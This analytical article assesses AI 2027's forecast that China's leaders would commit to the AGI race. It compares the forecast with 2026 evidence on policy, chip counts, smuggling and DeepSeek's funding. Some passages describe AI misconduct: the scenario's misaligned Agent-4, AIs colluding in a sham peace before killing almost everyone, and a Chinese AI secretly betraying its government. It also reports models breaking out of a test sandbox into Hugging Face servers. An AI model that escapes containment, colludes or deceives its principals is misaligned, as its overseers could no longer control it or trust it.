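# "China Wakes Up": AI 2027's forecast that Beijing would commit fully to the AGI race

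## What AI 2027 says happens in China

"China Wakes Up" is a chapter of *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence written as a story. In the chapter, set in mid-2026, the leaders of the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) commit to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. They then begin to gather the country's AI chips and best researchers into a single project. "China Wakes Up" is also used more loosely for the moment when any government comes to believe that AGI is near and decisive, and acts on that belief. This is sometimes called a government wake-up, and a person who holds the belief is called "AGI-pilled" in slang.

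The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published AI 2027 on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written a similar forecast in 2021. The co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who wrote the supplement on chips; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts. The short biographies published with the scenario list backgrounds in forecasting, AI safety and AI policy, but none in Chinese politics.

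The title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about dates. In November 2025 the authors added a note to its website explaining that, at the time of publication, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), published at the launch, had already advised readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves perhaps one chance in five that events move as fast or faster. The Chinese part of the story assumes the same pace. China's leaders react to AI that is already speeding up AI research, so in a slower world they could plausibly make the same decision later.

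### The chapter step by step

Until mid-2026, the story is mostly about OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. By early 2026, OpenBrain uses its own model, Agent-1, in its research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without that help. This is an early stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The leading Chinese company is DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

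China starts from a weak position in AI 2027, with about 12% of the world's compute, the computing power (mostly from specialized chips) used to train and run AI. AI 2027 attributes this to a lack of government support and to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China relies on smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's best by about six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. They think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had something comparable to R1 for a few months before it released o1.

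The General Secretary, China's top leader, has so far avoided a big AI push. He wants China to excel at physical manufacturing, sees the American economy as an example of post-industrial decadence, and distrusts software companies. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that the CCP has been trying seriously to speed up its semiconductor industry, so his reluctance concerns software and AGI rather than advanced technology in general.

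Then hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race toward AGI, and the General Secretary "finally commits fully". AI 2027 covers this decision in two sentences and describes no event that prompts it and no argument against it. This makes it the least explained step in the chapter, although everything later in the Chinese story depends on it.

AI 2027 describes a "nationalization" that is more gradual than the word might suggest. The General Secretary starts by creating a mechanism for AI companies to share information. At first they share only ideas and spend most of their time finishing work already in hand. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow whoever has them to run it. They also split tasks between datacenters, so that one campus might train a new model while another runs research experiments. Over the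 course of a year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent.

The state also creates a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) for the collective at the Tianwan nuclear plant, which AI 2027 describes as the largest in the world. The zone is to hold a new mega-datacenter for DeepCent, along with highly secure offices and housing to which the researchers will eventually move. The site already has enough power for what would be the world's largest centralized cluster, but China is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it, and one or two American companies still have bigger clusters spread over several sites.

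China's weakness prompts two more aggressive ideas in the chapter. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces most American AI chips, though in mid-2026 this is only talk. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal the weights of OpenBrain's model. They think they can succeed, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now, which could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, and waiting for a more valuable model, by which time OpenBrain's defences might be too strong. The chapter ends before the leadership decides.

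### The chip arithmetic

AI 2027 measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so that different kinds of chips can be added together. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, converts each chip by its processing performance and leaves out any that is less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. On this measure, China's stock doubles from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026. The additional 1.5 million come from three sources.

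| Source of new chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Domestic Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

Domestic production supplies just over half of the new compute. Smuggled chips make up 2% of the units but 30% of the compute, so a small change in enforcement could noticeably shift the total. The smuggling figure is at least plausible in size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated that chips smuggled through 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide range.

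If 3 million is 12% of the world's stock, that stock is 25 million. This also fits Dean's projections of 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, since 25 million is about right for the months between.

AI 2027 forecasts that the DeepCent-led collective will use almost half of China's existing compute, or nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, wherever the chips are located. The rest mostly runs services such as social network recommendation algorithms, and much of it is in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. The CDZ gets over 80% of new chips, a share that passes 90% by the end of the year. The remaining new chips go to companies that had already placed large orders and do not want to give everything to the national effort.

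AI 2027 says the CDZ holds 2 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, or 40% of the national total. That implies about 5 million nationwide, up two-thirds in eight months, which is close to the 2.25-fold annual growth that Dean projects for the world. The figure for the site is slightly high. If China adds 2 million H100-equivalents after mid-2026 and sends 80% to 90% of them to Tianwan, the site should hold 1.6 to 1.8 million. Rounding or the transfer of some older chips could explain the difference.

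By August 2027 the CDZ has grown to 5 million chips, or 60% of the national total, which implies a little over 8 million nationwide. DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's chips at other sites. The combined 75% is less than the "almost all" in the scenario's main text.

Dean's supplement also gives China more compute than the story does. Dean expects China to keep about 12% to 13% of the world's compute through the end of 2027 and to devote 90% of it to AGI, which gives the Chinese effort about 12% of the world total. In the story, China has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027, so an effort using three-quarters of that would have 7.5%.

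These totals do not measure how well the chips work together. DeepCent needs more chips than OpenBrain for the same nominal compute because its chips are worse on average. They are also of several makes, which are hard to connect efficiently, and many cannot use Nvidia's software. All of this makes DeepCent's training code slower and more likely to fail. In the story, DeepCent largely overcomes these problems within a month or two, but only because a stolen American model does the engineering.

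### From the theft to the two endings

That model is Agent-2, the successor to Agent-1, and Chinese agents steal its weights in February 2027. By waiting, the leadership has gained a model that can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain detects the theft almost at once. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because the CDZ is cut off from outside networks and its internal systems are separated from one another. In AI 2027, then, China gathers its chips in one place partly for protection. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

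By August 2027, officials in Washington and Beijing fear that the other side could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. US officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Chinese officials ask similar questions, but from a weaker position, because China has 10% of the world's compute, against 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all US companies together.

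In August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, compared with six a year earlier, but the shorter lead represents more research. AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up research with a multiplier, the pace of algorithmic progress with AI divided by the pace without it. In mid-2026 OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 2, so a six-month lead was worth nine months to a year of unaided research. By August 2027 the multiplier is 25 in the United States and 10 in China. At the American rate, two months of work equals about four years of unaided research.

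Its leaders consider their options with more urgency than the Americans do. Doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights, while hawks urge action against Taiwan. China also has a natural interest in an arms control treaty, since it expects to lose the race, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. The Americans have studied what such a treaty might look like and would rather extend their lead. (The AI Futures Project itself favours a deal: according to Axios' *First look* (2026), its follow-up scenario, AI 2040, calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.)

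In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. They want to stop using it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, since DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and the story branches depending on how it votes.

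In the "race" ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. The General Secretary, who now fears both regime change and his own country's AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone, including in China. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models. DeepCent's AI secretly trades away China's interests during treaty negotiations in 2028, and in 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup removes the CCP from power.

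### Three links in the forecast

AI 2027 makes three separate claims about China, though its story runs them together. First, the country's leaders decide to pursue AGI in particular, rather than AI in general. Second, the state pools chips, data and researchers. Third, rivals race harder in response.

Any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right. A government could commit itself to AGI and leave the work to competing companies, much as the American government does for most of the story. Rivals could also race hard without any provocation from Beijing. OpenBrain is already trying to beat China in late 2025, half a year before the General Secretary changes his mind, and the American retaliation in 2027 is a response to the theft of Agent-2. AI 2027 describes no American response to the mid-2026 decision itself.

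The date of the first link is also somewhat uncertain. The chapter heading gives mid-2026, but Alexander wrote in the launch summary that China "wakes up" at around the same time as the US government, in early 2027, and mentioned the theft in the same sentence. Readers who use the chapter's date can check the forecast more than half a year earlier than those who use the summary's.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what comes after. The chapter dates China's commitment and the start of centralization to that period, and most of the escalation to later. Their confidence rests on how near the dates are and on straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Such trends can help estimate how many chips China will have, but they are much weaker evidence of what its General Secretary will decide to do with those chips.

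## Whether China's leaders have committed to AGI

AI 2027's first claim about China concerns a decision inside the Party leadership, which outsiders cannot observe directly. They can look for indirect evidence, the weakest of which is a statement by Xi Jinping, the General Secretary, or his colleagues naming AGI as a goal. Orders are stronger evidence, because ministries and provinces have to act on them, and spending is stronger still. The strongest evidence would be leaders giving something up for AGI, such as chips that factories wanted or some of their control over what chatbots tell people. China's government supports many technologies at once, so support alone does not show a commitment to AGI rather than to AI in general.

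In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate on whether China's leaders had committed to AGI, and the sceptics made the stronger case. They argued that private companies were driving Chinese AI, that officials were concentrating on practical uses, and that China had nothing like a Manhattan Project for AGI. ChinaTalk warned that this described early 2025 and could change.

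### The case that the commitment came early

The fullest argument on the other side is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), which the Jamestown Foundation published in October 2025. It traces AGI through eight years of Chinese policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, included general AI models and AI with "strong generalization capabilities" in its 2017 plan for the field. In October 2018, Xi gathered the Politburo, the Party's top officials, to study AI. He called the technology a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted frontiers. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI but thinks the speech presupposed the concept.

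In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from UCLA, directs the institute, whose task is basic research on agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city government adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew over 120 companies. In April 2025 Xi convened a second Politburo session on AI and told his colleagues to "win the advantage".

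Johnson mainly argues that spreading AI through the economy and doing frontier research are parts of the same strategy. Deployment brings revenue and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China general models under its own control. If so, a policy on factory automation is not evidence against an interest in AGI. An article in The Wire China likewise calls it a misconception to infer from Beijing's focus on economic growth that China is "not AGI-pilled".

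Johnson's argument shows that the state supports AI broadly and AGI research in particular, but it is less convincing about how much priority the state gives AGI. He reads the State Council's 2025 policy on agents and foundation models as a commitment to "applied AGI", but by that standard almost any government that promotes large AI models is pursuing AGI. He also cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson treats this remark as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but it is direct evidence only of what Alibaba's management believes or wants investors to hear.

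Wuhan is a more concrete example. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an attempt there to reach AGI through "embodiment", in which an AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and not only from stored text and images. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are putting AI services into the city's industry. Nearby, a Peking University institute with Zhu as its chief scientist is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions that draws on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials would use it to test policies and get early warning of trouble, and the AI would learn from the activity it helped to manage. The developers also give the AI values that suit the Party, which are meant to steer what it explores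 and learns. They expect this cycle of use and learning to produce AGI, and plan to extend the system nationwide.

The state clearly backs this work. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, included simulations of this type in its January 2025 guide for AGI research. But the computing power in Wuhan is modest. Hannas and colleagues put the capacity of the city's AI Computing Center at 400 petaflops in September 2024 and projected a citywide total of 30 exaflops in 2025. An H100 chip delivers about one petaflop at the precision most common in AI training. If the Wuhan figures use a similar precision, the center equals about 400 H100s and the city about 30,000, which is 1% of the 3 million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 forecasts for China in mid-2026. State bodies are funding a search for AGI by more than one route, but Wuhan is not evidence that they have committed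 much of the country's computing power to it.

### The clause in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the plan mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan. It includes a clause on 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the usual Chinese term for AGI. The State Council had used the same term in its 2017 plan for AI, but a five-year plan carries more weight because it sets the country's main priorities, which the Party usually considers when deciding which provincial leaders to promote.

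Readers disagree about what the clause commits China to. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". The phrase can therefore mean either AGI in AI 2027's strong sense or AI that handles many kinds of task rather than just one, which today's chatbots already do. Critics of the "AGI" translation first made this point about the 2017 plan, which officials wrote five years before ChatGPT appeared.

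Official usage of *tongyong* supports both readings. In June 2025, by Johnson's account, the industry ministry told its units to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models", where *tongyong* plainly means general-purpose. BIGAI has the full phrase in its Chinese name, and its aim of building agents with core human abilities is much closer to AGI in the strong sense. Shanghai's 2025 programme is harder to classify. It divides *tongyong* AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which looks more like a list of research areas than a description of one machine.

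The length of the clause may matter more than its translation. It takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, which is very little for a goal that leaders rank above others. The plan gives more prominence to industry, including an ambition to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". Party writers kept that emphasis when they explained the plan. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article by Yang Jianlei in the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, quotes the plan's passage on data, industry and economic development, describes AI as a new kind of production tool, and rejects the idea that it is mysterious "digital life". The clause is good evidence that officials are now supposed to pursue AGI, but not that it is their top priority.

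### AI for factories and offices

In August 2025 the State Council issued "AI Plus", a policy that calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for their use everywhere by 2035. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), Arcesati treats these percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, not as firm targets. A September 2026 People's Daily article, *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. That is far below 70%, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

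Arcesati expects Chinese policy to concentrate on industry, science and self-reliance in chips, and contrasts this with the billions that Americans are spending to pursue superintelligence. Subsidies in Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, are a small piece of evidence that industry takes priority. The city pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry, according to American Affairs. The national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of funding, but these larger sums are less informative because they are for the AI industry in general.

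*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports interviews with a dozen experts, including Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan said that Xi sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. He thinks Americans fit each safety incident or mathematical result into a story about the approach of AGI, while China's leaders interpret the same evidence without that conclusion in mind. He still called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

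The enthusiasm for applications may also have a practical cause. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing along other lines partly because of Beijing's policy and partly because of constraints on the industry. If so, some of that enthusiasm is a response to those constraints and could weaken if Chinese companies had more computing power.

Johnson expects the state to promote deployment and frontier research together, so AI Plus does not refute Johnson's view. But Johnson's evidence does not show that AGI is the state's first priority. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet settled on one approach, which fits both sets of facts better. Some Chinese researchers hope to reach AGI by scaling up language models, and others through robots and self-driving cars. In the most influential view, AI is a general-purpose technology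 like electricity, whose benefits go mostly to those who find uses for it. The state supports all of these paths, while provinces and cities compete to carry them out.

### What the companies want

The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI far more openly than its political leaders do. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more strongly than most people think, though he called himself an outlier on this. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and other companies have talked about self-improvement on earnings calls. Chorzempa thinks the companies see themselves as fast followers who can let American labs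 deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results.

Chinese developers' interest in self-improvement became more visible during 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that they were trying to close the gap after Anthropic described its Mythos model as edging closer to recursive self-improvement. By November, Zhipu, another leading developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected these remarks and concluded that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's comments suggest that Alibaba, at least, is an exception.

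In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues draw on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. They report that the labs' working definition of AGI is AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and that the labs treat it as one long-term goal among several. This definition is close to AI 2027's, but the labs place much less weight on the rapid self-improvement and decisive lead that AI 2027 predicts will follow.

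In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese scientists, like Americans, expect machines to improve themselves, but mostly through contact with the physical world. They expect AGI to emerge slowly as robots act, fail and learn, whereas Americans more often expect it to come suddenly, from software alone. Qian suggests that each country's view reflects what it already has, since China has a deep robotics supply chain and fewer advanced chips, and the United States has the opposite. A leader who expects AGI to arrive gradually through factories and robots can pursue it with AI Plus and has no reason to order a crash programme.

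Companies' ambitions may still influence the state, especially since the state now owns part of DeepSeek. But that stake does not show that officials have adopted the goal of DeepSeek's founder.

### Official reactions in 2026

If the American models of 2026 had convinced China's leaders that AGI was near and decisive, the official press would probably show some sign of it. Most of what it published concerned safety, political control and economic growth. In May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, called AI a strategic question for China in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article for the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. In July, Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, took from the speech the points that AI is a new engine of growth and should be a trusted tool of humanity.

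That same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test they were taking. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong Yan blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach and concluded that countries should keep developing AI while governing it better. The commentary does not call for China to build such models first.

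The clearest statement from a security official came in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen was worried about hostile uses of AI and weaknesses in critical systems. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reported that Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow AI development at the time. That refusal is equally consistent with racing for AGI and with wanting AI in every factory.

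In a September essay, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou Li (2026) noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou thought that the gap with the United States was narrowing and that cheap models with public weights strongly challenged closed American ones. Later that month, President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson answered that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This reply was a diplomatic courtesy and is little evidence of what Beijing expects from the technology.

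The strongest sign of a change came in mid-November, when an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The article also did not call for slowing down. The official press had covered the subject before, in Zhong Yan's July commentary and in a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with the researcher Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", in February.

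Even if the *Qiushi* article reflects the leadership's thinking, it would show only that leaders take very powerful AI seriously. A government wake-up would also require them to want to build it before anyone else. Fear of losing control of it could instead make them more careful. In AI 2027, China's leaders commit to the race before they develop that fear.

Chinese media's treatment of AI 2027 is further, weaker evidence. In April 2025 its website was accessible in China without special software, and articles about the scenario appeared within a day. One ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, with a timeline that left out everything about China. On the video site Bilibili, a user posted 46 minutes of an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander but not the later part on the race with China. Discussion was freer on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread drew over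 155,000 views and many contributors complained of an anti-China bias. A blogger on Tencent News joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule. If the authorities had considered the AGI race a pressing security matter, they would probably have imposed a more uniform line. The inconsistent omissions look more like caution by individual authors and editors, and they date from a year before the supposed decision.

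### The leader, the hawks and the decision

AI 2027 portrays its General Secretary as favoring manufacturing and reluctant about AI. AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan and Sheehan's comments about Xi support the first trait well, but there is much less evidence for the second. Xi had held a Politburo session on AI before the scenario came out, and he held another about three weeks afterwards. He may still doubt that AGI is near or decisive, but he already believed that AI matters.

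No identifiable group of hawks has pressed in public for a race to AGI. Chen's essay was about the dangers AI poses to the regime, though as head of state security he would be a natural hawk. Party leaders argue in private, so the lack of public advocacy is weak evidence that no such group exists.

There is also no public evidence of a sudden decision in mid-2026. Official documents show support growing over almost a decade, with AGI as one goal among many. On Johnson's account, China's leaders committed years before the chapter's date, while the sceptics think they still had not done so by December 2026. The leaders could have given a secret order, but it would matter only if it moved chips and researchers, which outsiders can partly track.

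## Whether China has pooled its chips and researchers

A national project as large as the one in AI 2027 would be hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a datacenter that draws gigawatts of power, and companies that had merged their research teams would have little reason to keep releasing rival models. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of such a site or merger. AI 2027 was much more accurate about China's share of the world's compute and how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones.

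| AI 2027's picture of 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state creates a mechanism for companies to share research | No known mechanism, though most leading labs publish their weights |
| The best researchers start to merge into one collective | The leading labs remain separate and compete |
| One site has enough power for the world's largest cluster | One of China's largest sites has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest |
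| One project uses almost half of national compute | No sign of this, and frontier training relies largely on chips abroad |
| China has about 12% of world compute | About 10% |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Three to four months behind on most recent measures |

### Rival labs with open weights

In AI 2027, Chinese companies are sharing model weights by the end of 2026. Most of the real companies do share theirs, but they publish them for anyone to download, including American competitors. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) shows three versions of Zhipu's GLM-5 between February and August 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. Later that month, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to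 US Rivals*, 2026).

Publishing a model's weights achieves part of what AI 2027's sharing mechanism would, because any lab can then run and study a rival's model. But a lab can still keep its training methods and data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* left open whether Beijing would license such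 models, lock them down or leave them alone. If it locked them down, Chinese labs could no longer learn from each other through public releases, and the state would have more reason to build a private channel between them.

Graylin and colleagues write that the 2025 Shanghai exhibition featured more than 100 models and that the total has since dropped dramatically. They describe this as consolidation, with some regional champions surviving, but do not report that the state moved researchers from the losing companies into one team. Johnson, in a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, calls China's technology planning "increasingly centralized", but central planners can set the same goal for many organizations without merging them.

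### The state's share of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the clearest case of growing state involvement. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays figures on the company's two funding rounds from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State investors provided 2% of the money in the first round and about 27% in the second, which raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October 2026. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into each round. In the second round, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the financial firms CICC and Citic Securities each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan.

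These percentages are shares of the money raised, and the state's share of the company is much smaller. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek. If each investor's stake matches its contribution, state investors got about 4.7% of the company in that round (27% of 17.3%), on top of a small stake from the first. The state's share could be somewhat higher, because the 27% appears to leave out chipmakers such as SMIC, which have state shareholders.

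In DeepSeek's first funding round, investors agreed to keep their shares for five years unless the company listed sooner. Every investor except the national AI fund also had to put its money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and give up its votes. The state therefore has votes that the other investors in that round lack, but Liang remains in charge. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described the round as strengthening his control.

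DeepSeek's reasons for raising so much money are further evidence against a national pool. According to The Information's sources, the company doubled its fundraising target partway through because top Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and it feared that the AI industry was in a bubble. DeepSeek was raising money to buy chips that a lab at the center of AI 2027's project would expect the state to assign it.

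State money has also gone to DeepSeek's competitors. Forkast reports that state-backed investors took part in Moonshot's $3.5 billion funding, and that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. Graylin and colleagues found that both central and local governments want stakes in AI startups, but companies with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. They also found Beijing reluctant to let its leading firms list abroad, which limits their access to foreign capital. So far the state appears to be investing in several companies more than running a single project of its own.

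### China's share of the world's chips

According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China had about 10% of the world's AI compute. China had 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. The United States had acquired 72% of all AI compute since 2022 and 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026, so its lead was growing. AI 2027 forecast a similar division, with 10% for China and 70% for American companies, but for August 2027, about a year later.

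Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher estimate of China's share of global computing capacity, 21%, compared with 46% for the United States (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures are for computing capacity in general, so they may include many machines that are of little use for training AI.

China may nevertheless have more compute in absolute terms than AI 2027 expected. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites a July survey by Epoch AI of more than 60 very large sites, which together have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, well above the scenario's 25 million. If China has 10% of that total, it has the equivalent of 4.4 million H100s, compared with 3 million in the scenario. This calculation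 is rough because China's share and the world total come from separate estimates.

Domestic chips have grown about as much as AI 2027 predicted, at least by market share. In the scenario, they supply just over half of China's new compute. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reports that domestic suppliers had passed 50% of the Chinese AI chip market by July 2026. These suppliers include Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a news digest, relays a Bloomberg report that Cambricon planned to more than triple its output in 2026. Government policy helps these companies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China's localization policies are steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of its market.

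Smuggling has continued too. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China, were running in at least two Chinese data centers linked to Megaspeed, a company now on a US blacklist (collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). AI 2027 expected smugglers to bring in the GB300, though the report does not confirm the scenario's figure of 60,000. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* gives some idea of the scale by comparing the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is one explanation for the difference, which covers only the route through Malaysia.

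### Chips that Beijing cannot move

AI 2027's list of new Chinese compute omits chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, which may be the most important ones for frontier research. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese labs use through partners abroad. Because Beijing cannot move those chips to Tianwan, pooling the compute inside China would do less for its best labs than the chapter implies.

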